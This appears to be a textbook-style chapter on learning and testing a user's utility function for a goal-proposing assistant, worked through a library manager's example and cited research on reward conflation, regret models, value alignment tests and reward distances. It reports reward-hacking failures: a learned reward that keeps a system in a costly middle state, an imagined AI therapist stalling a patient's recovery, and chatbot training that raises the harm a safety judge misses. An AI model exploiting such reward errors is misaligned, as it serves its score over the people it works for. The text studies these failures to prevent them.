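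If the largest loss is more than Ruth would accept, the assistant should ask another question before proposing anything. Evening opening and the campaign have the same expected utility when 10 hours of overtime cancel out 88 extra visits, so the assistant can ask whether she would accept 10 more hours of overtime for 88 more visits. After she answers, every remaining utility function favours the same goal, so the assistant doesn't need to find her exact weights.

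## Separating what people want for itself from what they want as a means

So far the assistant has assumed that Ruth wants the features in her utility function for their own sake. Some of them may only be steps towards something else. Suppose her staff visit local schools to sign children up for library cards, and Ruth approves each visit because she expects some of the children to become regular readers. A typical visit signs up 40 children, and 4 of them become regular readers. The assistant can explain her approval by giving each sign-up a utility of 1 and regular readers none, or by giving each regular reader a utility of 10 and sign-ups none. A typical visit has a utility of 40 either way, so the assistant cannot tell from her feedback on typical visits which utility function is right.

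If Ruth wants sign-ups for their own sake, the assistant should propose more school visits, perhaps with a prize for every child who takes a card. If she wants regular readers, it should propose finding out why 36 children in 40 never come back. It can then use its outcome model to calculate the value of a sign-up as a means to that end. If a regular reader is worth 10 and one sign-up in ten produces one, a sign-up is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1. If the school then opens its own library and the chance falls to 0.02, the value of a sign-up drops to 0.2 without any new feedback from Ruth. An assistant that had recorded sign-ups as valuable in themselves would still score each one at 1 and keep proposing visits that bring in almost no regular readers.

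The mistake does more harm in an assistant that proposes goals than in one that waits for instructions, because the first would keep suggesting the visits itself. Asking for Ruth's approval may not correct the mistake. Each time she says yes because she still expects readers, the assistant gets more evidence for the wrong utility function.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the first case the assistant should cook vegetables more often, and in the second it should look for a healthier ice cream.

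### How a small error can ruin the result

Marklund and colleagues call the error conflation, and define it using two quantities. The reward r(s) is how much a person likes being in situation s for its own sake. The value V(s) is the total reward she can expect from s onwards under the best policy, measured relative to the long-run average. A learned reward r̂ conflates the two if, after rescaling, it is a mixture of them:

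c × r̂(s) + k = (1 − d) × r(s) + d × V(s)

The degree of conflation, d, is above 0 and at most 1. The formula includes a positive constant c and a constant k because multiplying a reward function by a positive number, or adding the same amount everywhere, doesn't change which policy has the highest average reward.

The paper's main example has three states, and at each step the system chooses whether to stay or move. The paper uses the variables M for the reward at the end state and ε for the chance of leaving the common state. This section uses M = 20 and ε = 1/100.

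| State | True reward | What happens if the system moves |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | It reaches the middle state with probability 1/100 and otherwise remains where it is |
| Middle | −1 | It reaches the end state |
| End | 20 | It returns to the common state, and it cannot stay |

The middle state is only a means, because entering it lowers total utility by 1 and is worthwhile only because the end state follows. A system that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one in the middle and one at the end, so it gains 19 units of utility every 102 steps, or about 0.19 a step.

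Now suppose the learned reward is right about the common and end states but gives the middle state 1 instead of −1.

| Policy | True reward per step | Learned reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Always stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Always move | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Move to the middle state and stay there | −1 | 1 |

The policy that scores highest under the learned reward is the worst one available, and the system would have done better by never leaving the common state. The learned reward still rates the end state 20 times as highly as the middle one, but collecting that 20 means going back to the common state for about 100 steps, whereas the system can collect 1 at every step by staying in the middle state.

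A learned reward of 1 in the middle state corresponds to a degree of conflation of about 0.10, and with these numbers anything above about 0.06 causes the failure. Marklund and colleagues' Theorem 1 shows more generally that, however small the minimum degree of conflation, a large enough M and a small enough ε will make the policy with the highest learned reward earn −1 a step. Their proof requires fairly extreme values (M above 900 and ε below 1/30 when d is 0.1), but the example shows that much milder values can cause the same failure.

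### How ordinary feedback produces it

Theorem 2 shows how conflation can arise. Marklund and colleagues assume that people judge an unfinished course of events by its rewards so far plus the value they expect to follow, as in Marklund and Van Roy's earlier choice model. The standard program assumes that people only add up rewards.

When people compare two single steps from the same state, the reward of that state cancels out, so their answers depend only on the values of the two states they could reach. The program's model does not include value, so it records the whole difference as reward. By the theorem, if there are unlimited comparisons of this kind and they link all the states, the learned reward equals V plus a constant, so the degree of conflation is 1.

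Theorem 3 applies this to the three-state example. The program would learn rewards of 0, 18.6 and 19.8, and would stay in the middle state permanently. It would stay there for any ε between 0 and 1 if M is greater than (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is about 1.01 here. The method therefore fails in almost every case where going to the end state is worthwhile. If people compare longer stretches of events, the program learns a mixture of reward and value, but Theorem 1 gives little reason to think that a mixture is safe.

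Theorems 1 and 3 cover only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect the same failure in environments that share two of its properties:

- Some states have high reward, but the system cannot visit them often.
- Some states have high value and the system can visit them often, but their own reward is well below average.

With school visits, a child becomes a regular reader only once, but the staff can sign up more children every week, though this takes time. The researchers have not proved a general theorem, and they concede that a real learned reward is unlikely to be the exact mixture of r and V that their definition requires.

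A real program behaved similarly in a 2018 study by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, where it learned to play the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from human feedback. The player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but the program climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The learned reward was high at the top of the ladder because the key came next, and finishing the level would have ended the game.

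Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. A patient starts by resisting a compulsion for perhaps a minute, then builds up to longer periods. A system that had learned to value the one-minute exercise could propose it indefinitely, since a cured patient would stop coming and bring no further reward. Unlike the system in the three-state example, this therapist needs the patient's cooperation, which the patient can refuse. But a patient who trusts the therapist may take a long time to notice that the exercises aren't getting harder.

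### Modelling preferences by regret

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, also reject the assumption that people add up rewards. They suggest that people compare how good the decisions were. The regret of a stretch of events is the total reward that its decisions gave up compared with the best ones:

regret = Σ (V(s) − Q(s, a))

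V(s) is now the total reward from state s under the best decisions, and Q(s, a) is the total reward from taking action a in s and making the best decisions afterwards. The probability that a person prefers the first of two stretches to the second is σ(regret of the second − regret of the first).

Suppose a van loses 1 point for every step and starts five steps from its destination. If it drives two steps closer, it has lost 2 points and will lose 3 more, which is the best possible total, so its regret is 0. If it drives two steps away, it has also lost 2 points but will lose 7 more, so its regret is 4. Someone who only added up the rewards so far would have no preference between the two drives. The regret model predicts a 0.98 probability that a person prefers the drive toward the destination.

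Knox and colleagues tested both models on 1,812 preferences from 50 people, who had learned the rules and rewards of a delivery game before comparing short drives. The average loss, which is lower when a model predicts better, was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. These losses mean that the regret model gave people's actual answers a typical probability of 57%, compared with 54% for summed reward and 50% for guessing. The difference is modest, but the regret model also produced near-optimal driving more often when the programs trained on about 18 to 90 answers. Both models did well with larger training sets, although the researchers had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the summed-reward model. Without those comparisons, it had driven worse than a van moving at random.

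A later test in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* supports the same conclusion. Ten people were trained to judge by summed reward in the delivery game and then given a new game with a spaceship. Summed reward fitted their answers less well than regret fitted the answers of ten people without that training.

None of this establishes that people judge decisions and ignore expected results. When two drives start in the same place and involve no chance, the regret model makes the same predictions as one that adds the rewards so far to the correct value of where each drive ends. The two ideas can differ when chance is involved. For example, someone who judges results prefers a winning lottery ticket to no ticket, but someone who judges decisions may think buying the ticket was a mistake. *Influencing Humans* includes one experiment with chance, in which tunnels sent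 the van to random places. The experiment tested two ways of wording the question on groups of ten, and neither wording produced a significant shift towards the model it was meant to favour.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) show in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that if people judge by regret but the program assumes they judge by summed reward, the program learns the advantage of each action, Q(s, a) − V(s), which is 0 for the best action and negative for the rest. Using the exact advantage as a reward does not change which policies are best. In the three-state example, moving on from the middle state would score 0 and staying would score −1.19, so the system would move on.

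The program in Theorem 2 could learn from the same judgement, that moving on is 1.19 better than staying, and still fail. It assigns rewards to states, so it learns that the end state is worth 1.19 more than the middle one, but the middle state keeps its high score however long the system stays there. Ruth's assistant is vulnerable to this problem because its utility function scores outcomes. Scoring actions doesn't fully solve the problem, because the program learns only an approximation of the advantage. If errors give some loop of actions a positive total, the system can repeat the loop for ever and collect that total each time.

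Using regret makes learning slower, because the program has to keep recalculating the best policy as its estimate of the reward changes. The regret model also assumes that people can recognise good decisions, so it has the weakness that Marklund and Van Roy pointed out, of treating mistaken expectations as odd preferences. Suppose Ruth thinks that one child in ten becomes a regular reader, but the true figure is one in fifty. An assistant that knew the true figure, and assumed she did too, would have to conclude that she is enthusiastic about school visits because she likes sign-ups for their own sake.

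### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to ask about final outcomes. If Ruth compares two school years after both have ended, she has much less to anticipate. In Marklund and Van Roy's simulation, comparing courses of events with the same ending helped more when the researchers made the person's expectations up to eight times as strong. Hindsight feedback relies on the same principle, and people have tested it in short shopping tasks. The drawback is that Ruth may have to wait a year to see which children keep coming. The assistant also has to decide what counts as the final outcome. Ruth may want regular readers partly because the council funds libraries according to use, in which case the readers are also a means to funding.

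Asking Ruth why she wants school visits takes one question and no waiting, but none of the studies described here tested this approach, and the reason she gives may not be her only one. Some evidence suggests that a question's wording can affect what people take into account. *Influencing Humans* asked nine people which path had "better immediate outcomes" and another nine which path they preferred. Answers to the question about immediate outcomes were slightly but significantly closer to summed reward, so the wording may have helped people set aside what would happen next. Training people to calculate summed reward or regret had a larger effect within one game. But in the spaceship game, the people trained on regret showed no shift towards it, and they reported more trouble concentrating than those trained on summed reward.

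The assistant can also vary whether the means leads to the end. It might ask Ruth whether she would prefer 40 new cardholders who never return or 4 new regular readers who joined without a school visit. She would choose the cardholders if she cared only about sign-ups, and the readers if she cared only about regular readership. Offering Alice a healthier ice cream would similarly give her the end without the means. Hypothetical comparisons are easy to pose, but people may misjudge outcomes they have never lived with. Real examples can take a long time to turn up, and arranging a school visit that was bound to fail would be wasteful.

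A single answer also cannot rule out a mixture, such as 0.1 for a sign-up and 9 for a regular reader, which again makes a typical visit worth 40. Even slight conflation can do harm, so the assistant should check whether its proposals change when it sets the utility of sign-ups to zero. No study described here tested this remedy on people.

The assistant can also model anticipated value, as Marklund and Van Roy do. Their model is safer than summed reward if the designer is unsure how people choose, because a program that uses it can set every expectation to zero and still recover the right reward function when people do just add up rewards. A program that assumes summed reward cannot represent expectations at all. But Marklund and Van Roy have tested their model only on simulated people, and it needed thousands of comparisons. The single-step comparisons in Theorem 2 would not be enough alone,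 because the reward cancels out of every answer. Ruth's assistant could have less to learn if it asked her, before each school visit, how many of the children she expects to become regulars. It could then attribute that part of her approval to her forecast, though this is untested.

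## Testing the learned utility before it is used

Suppose Ruth's true weights are (1, −1), so 100 extra visits make up for 10 hours of overtime. Her assistant has learned (1, −0.2), so it treats overtime as a fifth as bad as she does. It can test for this mistake before it proposes anything, starting with the answers she has already given.

### Held-out comparisons and calibration

The assistant can set aside some of Ruth's comparisons, fit the utility function to the rest, and count how often the fitted function predicts her choice in the ones set aside. This takes no more of Ruth's time. The assistant shouldn't expect a perfect score, because under Bradley–Terry with β = 1, even her true utility function would predict only 73% of her choices between outcomes one unit apart.

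Ruth's few answers make the score imprecise. If the learned utility predicts 8 comparisons out of 10, its long-run accuracy could be from about 44% to 97%. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) used 300 held-out pairs to test a program that scores the helpfulness of chatbot answers. The program gave the preferred answer the higher score in 77% of pairs, which puts its long-run accuracy between about 72% and 82%.

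The bigger problem is that held-out comparisons resemble the ones used for fitting. If all of Ruth's months had 5 hours of overtime per 100 extra visits, the true and learned weights would both favour the busier month every time, so they would get the same score on the held-out comparisons. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that a test set shows only that a learned reward is accurate on cases like those in the set, and that a system that maximises the reward will reach cases unlike those.

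Calibration measures how well the assistant's confidence in its predictions matches its accuracy. If it predicts many choices with 80% confidence, about 80% of those predictions should be right. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. Suppose the assistant makes 20 predictions at 90% confidence and gets 14 right, and 20 at 60% confidence and gets 12 right. The gaps are 0.2 and 0, so the error is 0.1.

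This can reveal mistakes in the estimated strength of Ruth's preferences as well as their direction. If the assistant is equally overconfident everywhere, its weights may all be too large by the same factor, which doesn't affect its choice of goal. If the errors are concentrated in comparisons that depend mainly on overtime, the weight on overtime is probably wrong. The assistant should check those comparisons separately, although Ruth may not have answered enough of them.

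### Cases built to separate rival utilities

If two plausible utilities predict different answers to a new question, asking it can be far more informative than asking another ordinary one. The table gives three pairs of months, again with visits in hundreds and overtime in tens of hours.

| Pair | Utilities under (1, −1) | Utilities under (1, −0.2) | Chance that Ruth picks (1, 0) under each |
|---|---|---|---|
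| (3, 2.5) and (1, 0) | 0.5 and 1 | 2.5 and 1 | 0.62 and 0.18 |
| (3, 0) and (1, 0) | 3 and 1 | 3 and 1 | 0.12 and 0.12 |
| (4, 5) and (1, 0) | −1 and 1 | 3 and 1 | 0.88 and 0.12 |

The pair (3, 2.5) and (1, 0) exposes the mistake, because the learned utility ranks the two months in the wrong order. No answer from Ruth about (3, 0) and (1, 0) would expose it, because both utilities rank that pair the same way. In general, the two utilities disagree only when the busier month adds between 10 and 50 hours of overtime for every 100 extra visits, so the assistant should look for pairs in that range.

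One answer about (3, 2.5) still isn't conclusive, since Ruth would pick the quieter month only 62% of the time even if her weights were (1, −1). Her answer about (4, 5) would be much stronger evidence, but she would have to imagine a month with 50 hours of overtime, which she may never have worked. Her answers about several real months with milder trade-offs may be more trustworthy than one answer about an extreme month.

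To build a separating case, the assistant also needs a rival utility, which it can take from those that still fit Ruth's answers. Cases built this way can't reveal a mistake that all of those utilities share.

### What the utility ranks highest

The assistant can also show Ruth the few possible outcomes with the highest learned utility. Suppose opening every evening and all weekend would bring 1,000 extra visits but require 300 hours of overtime. The learned utility of this outcome is 10 − 6 = 4, higher than that of any month in the table, but its true utility is 10 − 30 = −20. Ruth would probably notice in seconds that the outcome is a bad one.

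Errors in the highest-ranked outcomes matter most, because the assistant will try to bring those outcomes about. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) built a reward function called Mirage for a simulated maze. It was identical to the true reward except near one spot on the wrong side of a wall, where it gave a higher reward than at the goal. A policy trained on the true reward scored −5.2, and one trained on Mirage scored −30.4. Random exploration rarely reached the spot, and an expert heading for the goal was even less likely to pass it, so ordinary behaviour gave little sign of the error. A list of places ranked by Mirage's reward would have had the spot at the top.

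This inspection finds only outcomes that the utility overrates. If Ruth would love a quiet reading room but the learned utility ranks it near the bottom, she won't see it on the list.

### A driver's test for values

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) worked out which questions would be enough to prove that an agent's values match a person's. They compared the result to a driver's test, a short set of questions that a tester can put to any agent. The tester only needs to find out whether the agent's reward function leads to good enough decisions, and can do this without discovering the whole function.

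Their definition of "good enough" uses the person's own reward function, R. A policy π′ is ε-value aligned with her if

V*(s) − V^π′(s) ≤ ε for every situation s

V*(s) is the total reward Ruth could expect from situation s under the best policy, and V^π′(s) is what she can expect if the agent follows π′. Alignment is exact when ε = 0. The condition covers every situation, so an assistant that does well in ordinary months but lowers Ruth's utility by 5 units whenever someone falls ill is not 1-aligned.

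#### Why good behaviour is not enough

A tester who can only sample an agent's actions, and who assumes nothing about how the agent chooses them, cannot prove exact alignment with any finite number of samples. For example, an agent that picks at random between the right action and a wrong one has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten questions. Brown and colleagues therefore assume that the agent is rational, meaning it always maximises some reward function.

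A rational agent can behave well even if it has learned the wrong reward function. For example, a reward function that scores everything at zero fits any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good. Gleave and colleagues describe a person who prefers A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent chooses A whenever it can, but if A becomes unavailable, it chooses C, the person's least preferred option.

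Good behaviour also occurred alongside a poor learned reward in the maze. One program learned a reward function and a policy at the same time, and its policy scored −5.05, slightly better than the policy trained on the true reward. A new policy trained on the learned reward alone scored −30.7. An assistant that proposes goals also uses its learned utility to choose actions that were not part of its training, so a record of good proposals would be weak evidence that the utility is right.

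#### The inequalities an agent has to satisfy

Brown and colleagues define the aligned reward set as all the reward functions that can't lead a rational agent astray:

ARS(R) = {R′ : every policy that is optimal under R′ is also optimal under R}

They assume that both reward functions are weighted sums of the same features. For each situation, the tester takes an action a that is best under R and an action b that is worse, and checks whether the agent's weights w′ satisfy

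w′ · (Φ(a) − Φ(b)) > 0

Φ(a) gives the discounted total the tester expects for each feature if the agent takes action a and then follows the person's best policy. Each inequality rules out half of all possible weights, leaving a half-space. If an agent's weights satisfy every inequality, they are in the aligned reward set.

Suppose Ruth can choose between (1, 0), (3, 2.5) and no change, (0, 0). Under her weights, (1, 0) is best. If the assistant values 100 visits at v and puts the cost of 10 hours of overtime at c, it has to satisfy two inequalities:

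- v > 3v − 2.5c, so c > 0.8v
- v > 0

The learned weights (1, −0.2) fail because 0.2 is less than 0.8. Weights of zero fail because the inequalities are strict. Weights of (1, −5) exaggerate Ruth's dislike of overtime fivefold, but they pass because they still rank the best of these three outcomes first. Adding the option (2, 2.5) would require c > 0.4v, which any agent that passes already satisfies, so the tester can leave that option out.

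Their Theorem 1 shows that a tester who knows R can verify exact alignment with any of four kinds of question.

| What the tester asks the agent for | How the tester uses the answers | Questions needed with k features |
|---|---|---|
| Its weights | Checks the inequalities directly | 1 |
| Its reward in chosen situations | Solves equations for the weights | At most k |
| The value it expects from situations and actions | Works out the rewards, then the weights | At most k(d + 1), if an action can lead to at most d situations |
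| Its preferences between courses of events | Gets one inequality from each answer | Varies, but random questions narrow the possible weights exponentially |

Ruth's assistant uses a weighted sum, so a developer can read its weights. A neural reward model has no short list of weights on agreed features, but the developer can still check which of two outcomes it scores higher.

#### What the experiments found

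In one small simulated world, a robot had to cross an island to reach a goal worth 50 points. It lost 50 points for each step in water and 1 point for each step on dry land. Two preference questions were enough to verify any rational robot: whether it would rather reach the goal than keep walking, and whether it would rather walk on land than enter the water.

Brown and colleagues then tried their methods on randomly generated grids, using agents with the wrong reward function. Tests based on weights or preferences caught every misaligned agent, but tests based only on which action an agent would take missed some. One of the action-based tests used situations in which a typical action would be much worse than the best one. It needed more questions as the grid grew, even when the reward function was no more complicated.

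They also built tests for a driving simulation without assuming that the person could state her reward function. A program asked her which of two short drives she preferred, repeated this for many pairs, and then removed redundant questions and those where the difference in value was below ε. The remaining questions formed the test. With simulated people, the best tests classified every reward function correctly, and one of them needed only six of the original 100 questions. Collecting more than 50 preferences helped very little.

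A pilot test using the researchers' own preferences reached at most 72% accuracy. To decide which reward functions were truly aligned, the researchers looked at a drive produced by each and judged whether it seemed reasonable. They admit that this method ignores situations a sensible driver seldom reaches, so the pilot gives little evidence of how the test would work for real users.

#### One test for many environments

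These tests all apply to a single environment, but a library changes. Theorem 2 shows that two specially built environments are enough to check an agent for every environment with the same situations and reward function. The tester first rescales the rewards so that the worst situation scores 0 and the best scores 1. In every other situation, the agent can stay or gamble between the best and worst situations.

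Suppose an ordinary month at the library scores 0.6 and the tester allows an error of 0.05. In one environment, the gamble offers a 55% chance of the best month, so the agent should decline it. In the other, the chance is 65%, so the agent should accept. An agent that makes both choices must value an ordinary month between 0.55 and 0.65.

The permitted error is ε(1 − γ)/2, so with γ = 0.9, keeping the error within 0.05 guarantees that the agent loses at most 1 unit of total reward. Brown and colleagues count the test as two questions, but each answer is a complete policy, so with 1,000 situations the tester would have to check nearly 2,000 decisions.

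#### Whether the assumptions hold

The guarantees depend on the agent and the person sharing the same features. If the features leave something out, such as Ruth's dislike of weekend overtime, neither the utility nor the test accounts for it. Brown and colleagues reply that a neural network can learn complicated features, and that robots can sometimes detect when their features fail to explain what a person does. A tester can also use a weighted sum that only approximates her values, but she then has no proof that the agent is aligned.

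The assumption of rationality is also doubtful for an assistant built on a language model, which may not consistently maximise its learned utility. And the exact tests require the tester to know the person's values already. If Ruth could write down her weights, the assistant wouldn't need to learn them. A test could be built from her answers instead, but errors in those answers would make the test less accurate.

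Research since 2021 has approached these gaps in different ways. Larian and colleagues' program works across several environments, but it teaches a reward function rather than checking one. Skalse and colleagues measure how wrong a reward function is, and Lee and colleagues test a judge that has no agreed list of features.

### How far apart two utility functions are

A pass-or-fail test doesn't distinguish an assistant that slightly underrates overtime from one that ignores it. A measure of distance between utility functions can, but comparing their raw weights isn't enough, because multiplying the weights by a positive number changes them without changing how they rank outcomes. For example, the weights (0.01, −0.01) and (−0.01, 0.01) are numerically close but rank outcomes in opposite orders.

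#### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. It first puts each reward function in a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters S, A and S′ are situations and actions picked at random, and E is the average over them. The formula cancels potential shaping. If shaping adds a bonus for arriving in s′, it also lowers the reward for leaving s′, so the first term in the brackets cancels the bonus.

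EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a sample of events, the coverage distribution:

distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance between two functions is 0 if they are perfectly correlated and 1 if they are opposite. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that two different functions can have a distance of 0, which is correct when they differ only by shaping.

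Ruth's utility scores finished outcomes, so there is no shaping to remove and the distance depends only on the correlation, which varies with the sample. If visits and overtime vary independently and by similar amounts in the sample, the correlation between (1, −1) and (1, −0.2) is 0.83 and the distance is 0.29. If every month in the sample has 5 hours of overtime per 100 visits, the correlation is 1 and the distance is 0, so the same mistake doesn't show.

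Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits the loss from using one reward function's best policy when the other is the true one:

loss ≤ 16 × K × ‖R‖₂ × distance / (1 − γ)

‖R‖₂ measures the overall size of the true rewards. K is the largest factor by which either best policy makes an event more common than it is in the sample. If a policy always produces an event that makes up 1% of the sample, K is at least 100. If that event never appears in the sample, there is no guarantee. The limit can be loose even with good coverage. With γ = 0.9 and K = 10, it is 1,600 times the product of the distance and ‖R‖₂.

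The Mirage reward function shows why coverage matters. Its distance from the true reward was 0.017 when measured on random behaviour and 0.00005 on expert behaviour, but 0.397 on a mixture of the two. The mixture reached the misleading spot because the expert's moves took the agent round the wall and the random moves then took it away from the goal.

Wider coverage can bring in events unlike those used to train the reward function, where its values may be inaccurate. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) identifies this problem in EPIC's standard form.

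#### STARC

Skalse and colleagues object that EPIC compares the loss with the wrong quantity. The rewards can be large even when the best and worst policies have almost the same total, and then a loss that looks small could be everything the person had to gain. Their family of distances, called Standardised Reward Comparison or STARC, removes both shaping and redistribution, and rescales the functions before comparing them. It guarantees that

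loss ≤ U × (best total − worst total) × distance

The loss is the true reward given up by switching to any policy that scores at least as high as the old one under the learned reward. U is a constant that depends on the environment and the version of STARC. Skalse and colleagues also prove a lower limit of the same form, so a large distance means that at least one switch that scores as high under the learned reward would be seriously harmful. EPIC has no such lower limit.

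A drawback of a STARC distance is that it depends on the odds in one environment. In the earlier example, a utility function ranked empty evenings above busy ones but had the right expected utility in autumn. Its STARC distance from the truth would be 0 in autumn, and the mistake would show up only if the distance were calculated with winter's odds. EPIC doesn't use those odds, so it would detect the difference from a sample that included busy and empty evenings. EPIC's guarantee also extends to new environments, as long as the sample covers what happens there.

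In tests on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with the actual loss, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. It was less precise for a simulated robot arm, where the researchers had to estimate it from samples. They estimated a distance of 0.90 between two equivalent reward functions, which should have been 0, and 1.71 between two opposite ones. The estimates ranked the two pairs correctly, but a developer using a fixed pass mark might have rejected a perfect reward function.

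Both distances require a true reward function for comparison, and Ruth's is unknown. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing reward functions learned by different methods, since one that several methods agree on is more likely to be right. The assistant could fit one utility to Ruth's comparisons and another to her corrections, then measure the distance between them. A large distance would mean that at least one utility was wrong. Both utilities could lack the same feature, so a small distance would be only mildly reassuring.

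### Testing a judge in stages

A learned utility can do well on a fixed set of cases but fail once a system starts pursuing a high score. Lee and colleagues therefore tested a safety judge before and during its use as a reward. The judge, Jev, is a commercial program that reads a chatbot's answer and returns the probability p that the answer is harmful. In the main version of the experiment, the chatbot's reward for answering a harmful request was 1 − p.

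Jev's confidence is p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. A developer can send answers to a stronger judge when Jev's confidence is below a threshold. The danger is a confident miss, a harmful answer that Jev passes with confidence above the threshold, so the stronger judge never sees it. The researchers looked for confident misses in four stages:

1. **Before training.** They fixed the wording of the question and chose the lowest threshold at which Jev's confident verdicts were at least 95% accurate on 100 labelled answers. This was 0.93.
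2. **Offline checks.** Jev confidently missed 30 of 267 answers that people had labelled harmful, or 11.2%, and never confidently flagged a harmless one. Its calibration error was only 0.014, so good calibration on average did not prevent one-sided mistakes. Two other safety classifiers missed 15 and 16 of the same 30 answers, when independent errors would have produced about 3 shared misses with the first of them.
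3. **During training.** They trained two chatbots with 7 or 8 billion parameters and used separate judges to identify harmful answers. They measured both the amount of harm that Jev confidently passed and its share of all the remaining harm. A run passed if the amount fell significantly.
4. **Human audit.** Two people labelled 200 answers from near the end of two runs. Among 60 answers that Jev had passed and another judge had flagged, the final labels counted only 13.3% as harmful.

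The two measures in stage 3 can move in opposite directions. In one run, confident misses fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of all answers to harmful requests, but rose from 14.3% to 18.1% of harmful answers. The second figure rose because training removed the harm Jev could detect faster than the harm it couldn't, so the rise alone doesn't show that the chatbot had learned to exploit Jev's blind spot. Confident misses fell as a share of all answers to harmful requests in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward. The fall was significant in seven runs, and the other four needed an audit.

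The result changed when the researchers rounded Jev's probability to a reward of 0 or 1. Confident misses rose from 2.41% to 3.93% in one run and from 2.00% to 3.74% in the other. But the success rate of harmful requests on HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark, fell from 28.7% to about 16.5%. A developer who checked only HarmBench would have accepted a reward that increased the harm Jev missed.

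Rounding also removes information. An answer with a 45% chance of being harmful gets the same reward as one with a 1% chance, so the reward doesn't train the chatbot to prefer the safer answer. This is another reason for Ruth's assistant to keep the sizes of the utility gaps.

Stronger judges also missed most of the harmful answers that Jev had confidently passed. Of the 10 such answers in the audit, the backup judge caught none, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one. The human labels were uncertain too, because the two annotators agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

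The early stages are cheap to repeat. When Jev's developer released a new version, rescoring 4,324 answers cost $0.14. The new version matched the old one on at least 98% of each dataset and made 29 confident misses, compared with 30 for the old version. Lee and colleagues recommend repeating the offline checks and the training test after an update, and all four stages after switching to a different judge.

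The evidence comes mainly from one commercial judge and two small chatbots, with two runs for most settings. The researchers set only the threshold rule in advance, and two of the four runs that needed an audit didn't get one. Judging an answer is also easier than judging a proposed goal, because a person can read the whole answer. Ruth's assistant could still use the third stage by generating hundreds of proposals without acting on any, then asking her about some of those with the highest learned utility. Nobody has tested this on a system that learns from outcomes.

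### Goals unlike any tested

Suppose the assistant corrects its weights to (1, −0.85), which pass the test that c must be above 0.8v. It then considers a summer festival that would bring 400 extra visits and 45 hours of overtime. The festival's learned utility is 4 − 3.825 = 0.175, so it seems slightly better than doing nothing, but its true utility is 4 − 4.5 = −0.5. Weights that pass the test can therefore still lead to a bad proposal, but the test limits how highly the assistant can rate it. With v = 1, any weights that pass give the festival a utility below 0.4, so the assistant would choose any goal it rated at 0.4 or higher over the festival.

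There is no such limit for a goal that involves something the utility leaves out. If the library shared a building with the school, Ruth might care most about noise. Noise is missing from the learned utility and from every rival the assistant used to build its separating cases, so the learned utility could pass every test. Gleave and colleagues likewise point out that any method that treats a reward model as a black box can predict only what happens in the kinds of events that the test included. Even Theorem 2, which covers infinitely many environments, assumes that the tester has already scored the situations in them.

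Before it proposes an unusual goal, the assistant should therefore compare the predicted outcomes with those in its tests. If the visits and overtime are within the tested range and nothing else important would change, the earlier test results are useful evidence. Otherwise it should treat the learned utility as untested for that goal, even if the goal is within every legal limit and has every required permission.

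The assistant could describe a month in the shared building, including the noise, and ask Ruth whether she would prefer it to an ordinary month. If her answer shows that noise matters, the assistant has to add noise as a feature and refit the weights. It then has to test the new utility function, because adding a feature can also change the weights on visits and overtime.

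## Choosing which goals to propose

Once Ruth's assistant has a tested utility function, it can score goals, but it still needs a way to come up with promising ones. In the worked example it had two, evening opening and an email campaign for lapsed members. A library manager could pursue thousands of others. The assistant also has to decide whether even the best goal it finds is worth Ruth's attention today.

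### Where candidate goals come from

The simplest source of candidate goals is a template with blanks, such as "stay open until a certain hour on a certain day". Four closing times and seven days give 28 candidates. A developer can check them all in advance, and each one mainly changes visits and overtime, which the learned utility already covers. But a template for opening hours can't generate other kinds of goals, such as holding a book sale.

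A language model can suggest goals that no developer foresaw, because it can read about what is going on in a person's life. In an example from *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (Nathani, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an assistant sees a half-finished shopping list and a text from the user's roommate saying they are out of soap, so it adds soap to the list. The model's suggestions depend on what people have written down. Ruth's inbox is full of staff requests and council deadlines but has nothing from people who have never visited the library. A model that reads it will tend to propose finishing things she has already started.

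The system can also find goals by exploring. Some robotics researchers work on open-ended learning, in which a robot practises with whatever it finds around it before anyone gives it a task. Since there is no task to reward, designers reward the robot for finding novelty, for meeting events it failed to predict, or for getting better at something. The robot then sets its own goals, and might practise moving a cup across a table because it can't yet do so reliably.

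Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024), in *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots*, point out that this works in a simple laboratory, where most of what a robot can learn will match some later request. A real building offers no end of things to learn, and a robot driven only by curiosity could spend its time on skills that nobody needs. It might also search someone's bag, break fragile objects or enter a forbidden room. They propose linking each goal that the robot sets itself to something a person wants, through three levels:

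- A purpose is what the person wants from the robot, such as fruit sorted into different containers.
- A desire is the robot's internal version of the purpose, and it doesn't depend on where the robot is. A designer can build a desire in, such as keeping the battery charged, or the robot can learn it from the user.
- A goal is a state that would satisfy the desire in one particular place. In one kitchen that could be bananas in a basket and pineapples in a case, and in another it could be apples in a pot and pears on a plate.

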